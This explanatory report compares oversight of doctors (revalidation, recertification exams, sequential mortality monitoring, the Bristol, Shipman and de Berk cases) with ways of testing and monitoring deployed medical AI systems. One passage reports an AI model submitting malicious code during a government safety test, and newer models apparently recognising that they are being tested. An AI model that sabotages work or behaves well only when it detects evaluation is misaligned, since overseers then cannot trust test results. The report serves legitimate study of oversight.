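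Revalidation made consultants more likely to stop clinical work. Among 19,334 consultants, those waiting for their first recommendation stopped at 2.3 times the pre-scheme rate, and those whose recommendation was a deferral or a report of not taking part stopped at 3.5 times the pre-scheme rate. These departures could have protected patients without anyone failing revalidation if the dangerous consultants were the ones leaving, but there is no good evidence that they were. The report's conclusions mention significant differences in death rates between those who left and those who stayed, but in its detailed analysis none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

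Sir Keith Pearson, who chaired the GMC's Revalidation Advisory Board, was more favourable in a January 2017 review for the GMC. He wrote that revalidation had strengthened oversight within healthcare organisations, "helping them to identify poorly performing doctors", according to MDDUS's *Revalidation requirements need greater clarity* (2017). Pearson relied on feedback from people involved in the scheme and on earlier research, whereas Archer and colleagues also measured patient outcomes. Both could be right, since better record-keeping and firmer management need not reduce deaths within a few years. In his own summary, *I hear and share doctors concerns about revalidation* (2017), Pearson asked the GMC to identify measures of the scheme's impact, which suggests it did not yet have good ones.

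He also worried that checks were lax for doctors outside managed settings, as National Health Executive's *Revalidation ‘settling well’ but GMC urged to cut burden on doctors* (2017) reports. In UMbRELLA's survey, only 70% of locums, who fill temporary gaps, had ever had an appraisal, compared with 98% of general practitioners. Archer and colleagues warn that stricter oversight in large hospitals may encourage some doctors to move to places with less of it.

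Australia's medical board rejected the British model and chose to check doctors over 70 and those who practise in isolation, according to The Medical Republic's *Revalidation process in UK not meeting its goals*. If those groups are riskier, more of the doctors a check flags will be dangerous. In the earlier example, 1% of all doctors were dangerous, and so were about 15% of those flagged. If the same check were used on a group where 5% are dangerous, nearly half of those flagged would be dangerous.

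### American examination scores and later discipline

Maintenance of certification (MOC) gives researchers an examination score to study, which British revalidation does not. *Physicians Passage of MOC Exam Linked to Fewer State Disciplinary Actions* (McDonald, Duhigg and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of about 48,000 general internists, doctors who treat a wide range of illnesses in adults. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) first certified them all between 1990 and 2003, and they had to pass another examination within ten years to keep their certificates.

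State boards disciplined the doctors who did not pass in time at 2.09 times the rate of those who did (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.39), after adjustment for age, sex, training and region. Discipline also became steadily rarer as scores rose. The hours of continuing education a state required made no detectable difference.

Boards disciplined only about 2% of all these doctors, so even with the risk doubled, the share disciplined among those who did not pass can't have been much above 4%. A regulator that used the examination to predict discipline would therefore be wrong about at least 95 of every 100 doctors it flagged. Some of those 95 may be dangerous doctors whom the boards never caught, but not passing is still far too weak as evidence to justify taking away a licence.

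It is also unclear why the two groups differ. Those who did not pass include doctors who never sat the examination, and a doctor with an addiction or a chaotic practice might both skip it and be disciplined by the board. The researchers adjusted for supervisors' ratings of each doctor's professionalism during residency, and the ratio barely changed. Doctors who sat the examination and failed were disciplined about as often as those who never sat it, which suggests that knowledge matters as well as diligence. This is decent evidence that scores are related to risk, but it doesn't show that retesting made any doctor safer. All the researchers worked for ABIM, which sets the examination.

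### Does the requirement itself improve care?

When ABIM first offered optional recertification, fewer than 10% of eligible doctors took it up, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*. Doctors who volunteer for an examination probably differ from their colleagues in many other ways, so comparing the two groups would not show whether retesting finds dangerous doctors.

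ABIM stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 1990 but let doctors who already had one keep it. This accidentally created a fairer comparison, because whether doctors had to recertify depended on when they were first certified rather than on their enthusiasm.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014), in *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to complete the programme in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. They followed about 154,000 Medicare patients and counted hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. Admissions rose in both groups, from about 37 to about 61 per 1,000 patients a year. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.1 admissions per 1,000, with a plausible range of 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more.

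That is strong evidence against a large effect on these admissions, though other kinds of care might have improved. Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group that faced the requirement, a saving of about 2.5%. The doctors may have ordered fewer unnecessary tests, but lower costs alone don't show that.

In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared everyday care at four medical centres for veterans in 2012–2013 by 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 whose certificates never expired. They found no significant difference on ten measures, such as blood-pressure control and cancer screening. With only 34 doctors in one group, several estimates were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. For example, the odds that a heart-attack patient received a beta-blocker,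 a standard drug, could have been anywhere from 43% lower to 90% higher.

According to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, one analysis put the average cost of these uncertain benefits to a general internist at $23,607 over ten years, and nearly 23,000 physicians signed a petition against changes to the programme.

All three studies concern doctors who were subject to the ten-year examination or exempt from it. The boards' newer format of frequent short assessments may do better at finding doctors whose knowledge is slipping, because a doctor who declines a year after a ten-year examination isn't tested again for another nine years. But a score based on a few questions is imprecise. If a doctor can answer 80% of all possible questions, luck alone will typically shift the score by about eight percentage points on a set of 25 questions and about four on a set of 100. A fall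 from 80% to 70% would be hard to see in one quarter's 25 questions but fairly clear in a year's worth. The short format therefore works as a screen only if the board combines results over time. Finding out whether it improves care would require new comparisons like the one by Gray and colleagues.

### When the aims get in each other's way

Appraisers need doctors to talk about their mistakes in order to help them improve, but doctors who fear being reported have a reason to keep quiet. One appraiser told the UMbRELLA researchers of deliberately leaving out the standard warning about an appraiser's duty to report concerns, because it made the meeting confrontational. Leaving it out may well have improved the conversation, but it also made the appraisal less likely to detect a dangerous doctor.

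Doctors who have to document their competence can collect the right documents without practising well. Over a third of those surveyed had chosen their own appraiser. A patient representative complained that doctors could also pick "easy" patients to give feedback. Allowing these choices is a serious flaw if the purpose is to find dangerous doctors, though it matters little if the purpose is friendly advice.

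AI developers face a similar conflict. If testers show a developer the cases its system got wrong, the developer can use them to improve the system, but those cases are then useless for testing it.

### Retesting after every update

Because AI systems are quick to examine, an overseer can test every new version. Giving the old and new versions the same cases makes small changes much easier to detect.

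Suppose the old version answers 92% of 2,000 cases correctly. On the same cases, the new version gets 50 wrong that the old one got right and 20 right that the old one got wrong, so it scores 90.5%. If the versions were equally good, the 70 changed results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. If the testers had used a different set of 2,000 cases for each version, a gap as large as 1.5 points would occur by chance about one time in ten.

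Luck is the main problem when a doctor is judged on 25 answers. When an AI system is tested on enough cases, the bigger danger is that the test measures the wrong thing, even if it does so precisely.

### Good answers that don't reach the user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 participants medical scenarios from a set of ten, and randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. Participants had to name a relevant condition and choose what to do about it. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

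| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. Testing the models alone would have missed this almost completely. The researchers blame the interaction between users and models. They also found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures.

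The models in this study are well behind those of late 2026, and the study may overstate how much of the problem remains. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* notes that the participants acted out illnesses from a script, that the models had no standing instructions for the task, and that none were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the gap. Doctors might do better with such a system than the public, because they know which details matter. But an overseer can find out whether either is true only by testing the system together with its users.

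### Training on the test, and recognising it

A high score can also come from memory. Developers train models on large amounts of text, and medical exam questions are widely available online, often with the answers. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to handle a similar patient.

Suppose 40% of a test's questions were in a model's training material. If the model answers all of those correctly and 80% of the rest, it scores 88%. A better model that answers 85% of new questions correctly, and had none of the test in its training material, would look worse. Testers can check for this by changing a detail in an old question so that the correct answer changes, or by comparing scores on questions written before and after the developer collected the training material. A sharp drop on the altered or newer questions suggests that the original score was inflated.

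A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replay of the scenario, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave well partly because they detect the test, in which case the result is a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

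That test concerned hacking, so it is only indirect evidence about clinical work. Still, examination questions are easy to recognise. They usually put all the relevant facts in one tidy paragraph, while real records are repetitive, include irrelevant details and lack some results. Testers could present the same case in both forms. If a system does much better on the tidy version, its examination score probably overstates how well it handles real records.

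### Hidden cases from real work

Overseers could address several of these problems by testing systems on a private set of recent clinical cases and regularly replacing some of them. Developers could not train on cases they had never seen, and a system would have more trouble distinguishing a test that used real patient records from ordinary use. The mix of easy and difficult cases would also be closer to the mix on the wards.

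The cases don't stay hidden for long, however, because when testers send one to a model on a hosting provider's machines, the provider receives a copy. A contract can forbid the provider to keep it, but retiring cases after a few uses is safer. Replacing them all at once would prevent testers from giving the same cases to successive versions, so it makes sense to replace only some each time.

Retesting takes more work when the test cases have to be replaced regularly. Suppose an overseer keeps 1,000 cases, tests a new version every two months and replaces a quarter of the cases each time. It would need 1,500 new cases a year, and if two clinicians each spent ten minutes agreeing on the right answer to a case, that would take 500 clinician hours. But the same cases can test every AI system that does the same job, so one shared collection would take far less work than having each hospital build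 its own. The testers would have to run each system with the instructions and tools used with patients, or they would miss faults introduced by a hosting company or a hospital.

Old records are good for testing AI systems on tasks where the record contains all the information needed, such as reading a scan or summarising a patient's history. They are much less useful for testing how well a system talks with patients. A record contains only the answers to questions that the original doctor asked, so nobody knows how the patient would have answered a different question. Testing conversation requires human participants, as in the study by Bean and colleagues, and a trial with more than a thousand people can't be repeated after every update. An overseer could reserve such trials for major changes and rely on results from actual patients in between.

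## How quickly outcome statistics can separate poor performance from bad luck

Results from actual patients arrive one case at a time, and the early ones depend mostly on luck. An overseer who acts on the first few deaths will stop many doctors or AI systems that perform well, but waiting for certainty leaves patients exposed to dangerous ones. Arms factories faced the same trade-off in the Second World War, and statisticians developed ways to weigh the evidence as each result came in. These methods became more common in medicine after two British scandals.

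### Bristol and Shipman

*An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), written for a public inquiry, compared death rates after children's open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and 11 other English centres. In hospital records from 1991 to March 1995, the death rate was 14% at Bristol and 7% at the other centres. Spiegelhalter estimated that Bristol's 62 deaths were 34 more than a typical centre would have had. He could adjust only for age, type of operation and period, but thought that sicker patients were unlikely to explain such a large gap.

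Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP), murdered patients for more than 20 years before his arrest in 1998. During that time, nobody was comparing death rates among different GPs' patients. By 2004, a public inquiry had confirmed 215 victims, most of them older women, and judged another 45 probable (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*).

Although Bristol's surgeons were trying to save their patients and Shipman was killing his, both cases made people ask how many deaths it takes before bad luck stops being a reasonable explanation.

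### A running total of evidence

A sequential test compares two explanations of a doctor's record. Let *p* be the predicted risk of a bad outcome for one patient, based on things like age and severity of illness. If the doctor is sound, the patient's risk is *p*. If the doctor is dangerous, the odds of a bad outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are *R* times as high. The risk then becomes

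*p*′ = *Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

Suppose the patient dies. That result is *p*′/*p* times as likely with a dangerous doctor as with a sound one, which simplifies to *R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*). If the patient survives, the corresponding ratio is 1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*). Multiplying the ratios for all the patients so far gives the likelihood ratio for the whole record. It's easier to add logarithms than to multiply, so each case adds

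*y* · log *R* − log(1 − *p* + *Rp*)

to a running total, where *y* is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. Each death raises the total and each survival lowers it a little. The death of a low-risk patient raises it more than the death of someone who was already very ill.

The overseer chooses two error rates in advance: α, the chance of flagging a sound doctor, and β, the chance of passing a dangerous one. The test flags the doctor if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α), passes the doctor if it falls to −log((1 − α)/β), and continues while the total is between these limits. If both error rates are 1%, the limits are log 99 and −log 99, or about 4.6 and −4.6.

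The upper limit works because a dangerous doctor is at least 99 times as likely as a sound one to produce any given record that reaches it. Even if every dangerous doctor eventually reached the limit, at most one sound doctor in 99 would, however often the overseer checked the total. Statisticians call such a test "anytime-valid". But an ordinary significance test, repeated at the 5% level after every case, will eventually flag every sound doctor, as Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) explain in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*.

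### How 610 cases can take four years or an afternoon

Suppose that the usual risk of death is 2% and that a surgeon's patients face doubled odds, which raises their risk to about 3.9%. Each death adds 0.673 to the total and each survival subtracts 0.020. On average, the total therefore rises per case by

0.0392 × log 2 − log 1.02 ≈ 0.0074.

With both error rates at 1%, the average total when the test stops is about 4.5, so the test needs an average of 4.5 / 0.0074, or about 610, cases. (The real average is slightly higher, because the last death usually carries the total a little past the limit.) A surgeon who does 150 operations a year needs about four years to reach 610. If outcomes are known at once, an AI system that handles 1,000 cases a day reaches 610 in 15 hours, and one that handles 1,000 an hour takes under 40 minutes.

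The number of cases depends heavily on how common the bad outcome is and how large an increase the overseer wants to detect.

| Usual risk | Increase in odds | Average cases needed | Surgeon with 150 operations a year | AI system with 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Doubled | 150 | 1 year | 4 hours |
| 2% | Doubled | 610 | 4 years | 15 hours |
| 2% | Up by half | 2,150 | 14 years | 2 days |
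| 2% | Up by a fifth | 12,300 | 82 years | 12 days |
| 0.2% | Doubled | 5,900 | 39 years | 6 days |

A busy AI system handles as many patients in a day as the surgeon in the main example does in four years, but this speed doesn't reduce the number harmed before the test stops. In both cases, about 24 of the 610 patients die, when 12 deaths would have been normal.

The test can also detect a slightly worse instance that incident reports don't reveal. In the earlier example, an AI tool missed 13% of strokes at one hospital and 10% at the others. A test designed to detect that difference needs about 980 strokes, roughly a year's worth at that hospital. During that time, the tool would miss about 29 extra strokes.

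An overseer who chooses *R* = 2 tolerates smaller increases. In the 2% example, an instance whose odds are up by about 44% is as likely to pass as to be flagged, so a pass doesn't mean its results are normal.

### Watching for decline

A surgeon who passes the test this year may get worse next year. If the overseer just kept adding to the same total, years of good results would push it far below zero, and the surgeon would have to use up that credit before the total could reach the upper limit. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, avoid this by never letting the total fall below zero:

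*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ),

where *W*ₜ is the score for patient *t*, calculated as before. The chart signals when *X*ₜ reaches a limit *h*. Since it never passes anyone for good, it will eventually signal even for a sound surgeon. The overseer therefore chooses *h* by asking how many cases should separate one false alarm from the next.

Steiner and colleagues tried the chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. With a limit of 4.5, a false alarm would come about every 9,600 operations, or once in nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after 215 operations on average. A chart that added up actual minus expected deaths, with the same false-alarm rate, would take 485.

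Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated another chart, which some hospitals use to compare expected and actual deaths. When six patients in a row died after a normal start, this chart was over its limit in only 32% of simulations, while the cumulative-sum chart was over its limit in every simulation.

Adjusting for patients' risk matters a great deal when comparing surgeons' death rates. At the British centre, the predicted risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Trainee surgeons lost only 2.5% of their patients, and an unadjusted chart signalled in 1995 that they were better than their colleagues. But they were doing easier operations, and consultants took over when an operation went badly. An unadjusted chart also signalled that one experienced surgeon was worse than the others, but both signals disappeared after adjustment.

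But risk adjustment can let surgeons improve their figures without improving their work. Steiner and colleagues note that the standard risk score leaves out lung disease and how technically difficult the arteries are to operate on, partly because surgeons themselves judge these factors. If the score included them, a surgeon who overstated them, even unintentionally, would always seem to do better than predicted.

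### When the alarms would have sounded

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a sequential test to the Bristol and Shipman records. The test could have flagged Bristol once the national register of heart surgery for 1991 came out. This is plausible given the size of the gap between Bristol's results and those elsewhere. When the usual risk of death is 7%, the test takes about 195 operations to detect a doubling of the odds, and Bristol was doing roughly 100 open-heart operations a year on children.

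The test could have flagged Shipman in 1985, 13 years before his arrest, or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison. By 1985 he had already killed more than 60 people, but most of his eventual victims were still alive. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that the result is only theoretical, because nobody had death rates for individual GPs at the time.

In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues applied a sequential test to the records of 23,020 heart-bypass operations performed in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2007. The state's yearly analyses had identified five cases in which a hospital had an unusually high death rate for the year. The test found all five and raised one false alarm. It could have warned the hospitals much earlier, since the public didn't learn of one failing programme's first bad year until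 at least two years after the data were collected. But the records had already been checked by hand, and all five cases came from two hospitals, so the study is only modest evidence that the test would work as well on raw data.

### Eleven GPs who were not Shipman

Finding Shipman in old records is easier than picking him out from thousands of innocent doctors. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) ran cumulative-sum charts for 1,009 GPs using deaths from 1993 to 1999. The charts flagged 33 doctors at a sensitive threshold and 12 at a stricter one. Shipman was flagged at both, but his result was not the most extreme.

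Five of the other 11 worked in West Sussex. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) examined their cases in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*. The five doctors' patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the rate expected for their age and sex. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. The rates were probably high because the five doctors looked after many people in nursing homes.

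This doesn't completely clear the doctors. In 39 cases the notes contained too little for either reviewer to say whether they would have signed the death certificate, and both reviewers knew which doctors they were investigating. Billett and colleagues also point out that care in nursing homes can be poor, so attributing high death rates to the homes may hide that problem.

The pilot adjusted only roughly for age and had no data on nursing homes. Even after adjustment for age, death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs. Aylin and colleagues allowed for some of this variation by making the charts less sensitive, assuming that competent doctors' rates also differ for reasons nobody has measured. Spiegelhalter and Best think such charts are feasible for GP practices with good data, but only as a screen that leads to cautious investigation.

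### England's hospital alerts

England has used the same kind of chart to monitor its hospitals since 2007. Imperial College London runs the system, which covers 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals). The system grew out of analyses for the Bristol inquiry and helped to trigger the investigation of severe failings at Stafford Hospital, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*.

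*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) counted 860 alerts up to October 2016 and examined what followed 154 alerts that England's care regulator had pursued. The hospital trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of these cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The 25% is the more useful figure, because anyone who carefully reads two dozen patients' notes will often find something to improve. Both figures depend on the trusts' willingness to criticise themselves, and no one did the same reviews where there had been no alert.

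A further 14% of the alerts came down to errors in how hospitals had coded their patients' illnesses.

The letter alerting a trust came a median of 15 weeks after a chart crossed its limit, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes typically took a year. For an AI system, collecting the outcomes automatically would eliminate most of that time, but somebody would still have to read the notes.

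### Too few operations to tell

In June 2013 the NHS in England published death rates for individual surgeons. The next month, researchers reported in the *Lancet* that many surgeons did too few operations for these rates to reveal poor performance. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) gives typical workloads of about 100 operations a year for heart surgeons and ten for surgeons who remove bowel cancers. With three years of data, about three-quarters of surgeons had done enough heart or hip-fracture operations, but only 17% had done enough bowel-cancer operations and only 9% enough operations to remove the gullet or stomach. The researchers worried that patients could easily take the lack of a warning about a surgeon as evidence of safety.

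Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, found much the same. The median surgeon had removed 55 colon cancers in three years, and the national death rate for the operation was 3%. If a surgeon with that caseload had three times the national death rate, there would be only about a 20% chance of detecting it from the published figures.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it matches a rule that flags a surgeon only after seven deaths in 55 operations. Flagging after five deaths would catch 56% of surgeons with tripled death rates and miss the other 44%, while wrongly flagging about 2% of average surgeons. For thyroid surgery, where fewer than one patient in 1,000 dies, Harrison and colleagues think a surgeon's whole career is unlikely to be long enough to reveal even a fivefold increase in the death rate.

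They recommend counting more common outcomes, such as complications, and analysing rare deaths by hospital. Hospitals can do this themselves. Pagel, Utley and colleagues set up monitoring charts at three British children's heart centres, as they report in *Real time monitoring of risk-adjusted paediatric cardiac surgery outcomes* (2018). Over two years, the number of deaths at each centre was within four of the number expected.

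### Tests chosen after the deaths

In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended its heart transplants. Newspapers had reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. Poloniecki and colleagues later applied seven statistical tests to all 371 transplants since 1986, comparing the 30-day death rate of 21% (79 deaths) with an assumed national average of 15%. At the end of the series, three tests indicated too many deaths and four didn't. A sequential test would have signalled too many deaths at the 56th transplant, more than a decade before the suspension.

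Across the seven tests, the chance of a false alarm at some point in the series ranged from 0.2% to 28%. Anyone who chose a test after seeing the deaths could have got an alarm or avoided one, and nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test chosen that way. The benchmark was also uncertain, since published estimates of the national death rate ranged from 9% to about 12%. One of the researchers was the hospital's medical director, which is a reason for some caution, but their argument about choosing tests afterwards doesn't depend on whether the hospital's results were good.

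A court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, to life imprisonment in 2003 for murdering patients. The number of deaths and emergencies during her shifts had first raised suspicion, and an expert told the court that the odds against such a coincidence were 342 million to one. She was exonerated in 2010.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) re-examined the expert's data in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*. De Berk had worked 201 of 1,734 shifts on three wards and was present at 14 of 27 incidents, compared with an expected three or so. The expert had calculated a probability for each ward and multiplied them, which makes any nurse who works on several wards look more suspicious. He had also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to have an incident on any shift.

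In practice, nurses differ in which shifts they work and how readily they call a doctor, and calling a doctor is what turns an event into a recorded incident. If innocent nurses' incident rates vary, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution with an average of μ per shift, the chance that a nurse has at least *k* incidents in *t* shifts is

(*t*μ / (1 + *t*μ))^*k*.

With *t*μ at 3.13 and *k* at 14, the chance is about one in 49. Among 1,000 innocent nurses with the same number of shifts, about 20 would have a record like de Berk's. Gill and colleagues call the assumed variation between nurses modest. That is debatable, because it implies that the incident rates of two randomly chosen nurses differ at least twofold two-thirds of the time. With less variation the chance would be smaller, but still far larger than one in 342 million.

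The data were also biased in ways that no formula can correct. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons and relied on the memories of colleagues who knew she was a suspect.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) compares such clusters to winning a lottery. Any one player is very unlikely to win, but somebody usually does, and with millions of health workers in the world, some will have terrible runs of luck. Murder by a health worker is also extremely rare, so a court has to compare two unlikely explanations instead of rejecting chance just because it is unlikely. The paper recommends temporarily hiding the suspect's identity from the people who classify the deaths.

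An overseer of AI systems could easily remove the system's name and version from cases before clinicians review them. No one can be imprisoned because of a false alarm about software, so it makes sense to investigate AI systems on weaker evidence than a court would need.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The AI system in the main example reached 610 cases in 15 hours only because its outcomes were known at once. If the outcome is death within 30 days, an instance that handles 1,000 cases a day will treat 30,000 patients before the first full result arrives. If the usual risk is 2% and the instance doubles the odds of death, about 580 more of those patients will die than usual. For a busy system, the delay in learning outcomes is a far bigger problem than the number of cases the test needs. The overseer can limit the harm by restricting a new version to a few hundred patients until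 their outcomes are known.

An instance with ten cases a day, by contrast, takes two months to reach 610 cases. If the developer releases a new version every two months, the test will finish just as a new version replaces the one it tested.

Hospitals never learn what happened to many of their patients. If a hospital learns the outcomes of a random tenth of its patients, the test needs ten times as many patients. But the missing outcomes are often not random. A patient whom an AI tool wrongly sends home may go to a different hospital when she gets worse. The first hospital will then record nothing bad, and the tool's error will look like a correct decision. To avoid this, the overseer could choose a small random sample of patients and try hard to find out what happened to each of them.

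### Errors that clinicians correct

Clinicians who catch an AI system's mistakes protect patients but also keep those mistakes out of the outcome statistics. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, clinicians catch four errors in five, and every uncaught error harms a patient. Another 2% of patients have bad outcomes for other reasons. The rate of bad outcomes then rises only from 3% to 4%, and a sequential test needs about 2,900 cases to detect the change. If the overseer tests the system's original answers, before anyone corrects them, 220 cases are enough.

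This is a strong reason to store the original answers. The overseer can have clinicians check a random sample of them. At ten minutes a case, checking 220 cases would take about 37 hours. The agreement rate, the share of answers that clinicians endorse, takes less work to measure and is available immediately, but clinicians may endorse wrong answers.

The overseer should still track patients' outcomes, because clinicians may stop catching the system's errors. In the same example, if the system stays the same but clinicians start catching only two errors in five, harm from its errors triples, and a test of its original answers would not detect the increase.

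### When the patients change

If sicker patients start arriving and their real risk rises from 2% to 4%, but the risk model still predicts 2%, the test will flag a sound AI system after about 600 cases. It will probably flag the instances at neighbouring hospitals too. If the test flags many instances at once, the overseer should suspect a change in the patients or a fault that all the instances share before blaming any one hospital.

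Updating the risk model fixes the first problem, but Steiner and colleagues warn that if an overseer keeps updating the standard using recent results, a gradual decline may go undetected. The remedy, as for a series of small updates that add up, is to compare the system's results with those from a fixed earlier period, after adjusting for changes in the patients.

AI systems could also distort the predicted risks, much as surgeons can. If a system writes the notes that the risk model uses, a new version that records more illnesses will make patients look sicker, and the system's results will look better than they are. Wherever possible, the overseer should predict risk from information the system didn't produce, such as age and laboratory results.

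### Ten thousand tests at once

If an overseer separately tests 10,000 sound AI instances, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 100 of them will be flagged. If the overseer also tests 100 dangerous instances and catches 99, about half of all the flags will be false. As with doctors, many flags are wrong because dangerous instances are rare.

England's hospital alerts have the same problem on a smaller scale. With 122 charts at each of roughly 150 trusts, there could be about 18,000 in total. Each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over a year, so luck would cause about 18 of the roughly 90 alerts in an average year.

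The alarm limit on a cumulative-sum chart must be set with particular care when the number of cases is large. A limit that gives one false alarm every 9,600 cases is reasonable for a heart unit. But if each of 10,000 AI instances handles 10,000 cases a year, the same limit would produce roughly 10,000 false alarms a year. In the 2% example, raising the limit by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays the detection of doubled odds by only about 310 cases.

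The most cautious approach is to divide the acceptable error among all the tests. To have only a 1% chance of any false alarm among 10,000 instances, the overseer gives each test an error rate of one in a million. Detecting doubled odds then takes about 1,850 cases on average instead of 610. That delay may be sensible if every alarm shuts down a hospital's system, but it is too long if an alarm only prompts someone to read some notes.

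False-discovery control is a compromise. Instead of trying to prevent every false alarm, it limits the share of flagged instances that are actually sound. One version works with the likelihood ratios from the sequential test. On each review date, the overseer ranks all *m* instances by their current ratios and flags the largest group of *k* instances in which every ratio is at least

*m* / (*kq*),

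where *q* is the acceptable share of false flags. With 10,100 instances, *q* at 10% and about 100 instances flagged, each needs a ratio of about 1,000. A dangerous instance reaches that after about 940 cases on average.

This rule limits the average share of false flags at each review even if the instances' results are correlated, as they probably will be when the instances are copies of one model. It requires the plain running total, not one that resets at zero. Like every test here, it also relies on correct predictions of each patient's risk. If the risk model underestimates the risk for all patients, the rule will flag sound instances everywhere.

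Testing each instance separately is also a slow way to find a fault that all of them share. In the 2% example, detecting a fault at one hospital takes about two months at ten cases a day. If 10,000 instances with the same caseload shared the fault, an overseer who combined their results and learned the outcomes immediately could detect it in about nine minutes. The combined results would need to be compared with an outside standard, such as death rates from before the system was introduced. Faults that affect only some instances may be easier to find by giving the instances identical cases and comparing their answers, which doesn't require waiting for patient outcomes.

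## How much deployed copies of the same AI model differ

Instances of the same AI model often perform differently even though their weights are identical files, because a host can load the right file and still run it badly.

### The same weights on different hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. Users complained that some hosts' copies of its K2 model were bad at tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to make other software do something, such as search a database. Moonshot therefore began sending each host the same 4,000 requests and comparing the responses with those from its own service, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

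One measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format. Another is whether the host's copy calls tools on the same requests as the official service. The score for this second measure is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and *R* is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made.

The table gives the share of valid tool calls for two K2 models in tests on 15 November 2025.

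| Host | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 87% |
| Chutes | 97% | 83% |
| AtlasCloud | 72% | 96% |
| Together | 72% | 85% |

DeepInfra made no format errors with one model and many with the other, while AtlasCloud did much better with the second. An overseer therefore couldn't approve a host once and assume it would run every model well.

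A copy can make valid tool calls at the wrong times. With K2 0905, every tool call from Groq's copy was valid, but it scored only 70% for calling tools on the right requests. Nebius's copy scored 51% and made 644 calls, compared with the official service's 1,274. Some disagreement with the official service is normal because the model's answers vary at random. When Moonshot retested its own service, the average score was 84%, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%.

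Moonshot sells access to the same models as these hosts, and its test uses Moonshot's own service as the standard, so a host whose copy called tools at better moments would also lose marks. But an invalid tool call is a fault by any standard, and in a hospital it could mean that a system recommends a drug without the interaction check it was supposed to run.

### Why a perfect copy can fail

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one of these gaps to its causes. vLLM is free software for running models. An engineer used it to run K2 0905 on Moonshot's 4,000 requests and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. There were three faults:

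- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's message instead of replying to it.
- If an earlier message was empty, vLLM turned it into a list, and the code for that list ended up in the prompt as text.
- vLLM discarded some usable tool calls because their labels were in a slightly different format.

After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, without any change to the weights. About a quarter of the calls still failed, often because the model called a tool that wasn't available for that request. Moonshot's own service has extra software that prevents this, but a hospital that downloads the weights doesn't get that software.

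Moonshot extended its checks in April 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many complaints about poor benchmark scores arose because hosts or users chose the wrong settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. But Moonshot also found widespread differences between hosts that settings didn't explain. The extended checks first confirm that a host applies the right settings, then test image reading, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can expose memory faults and damage from compression that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a host could repeat it after every major change.

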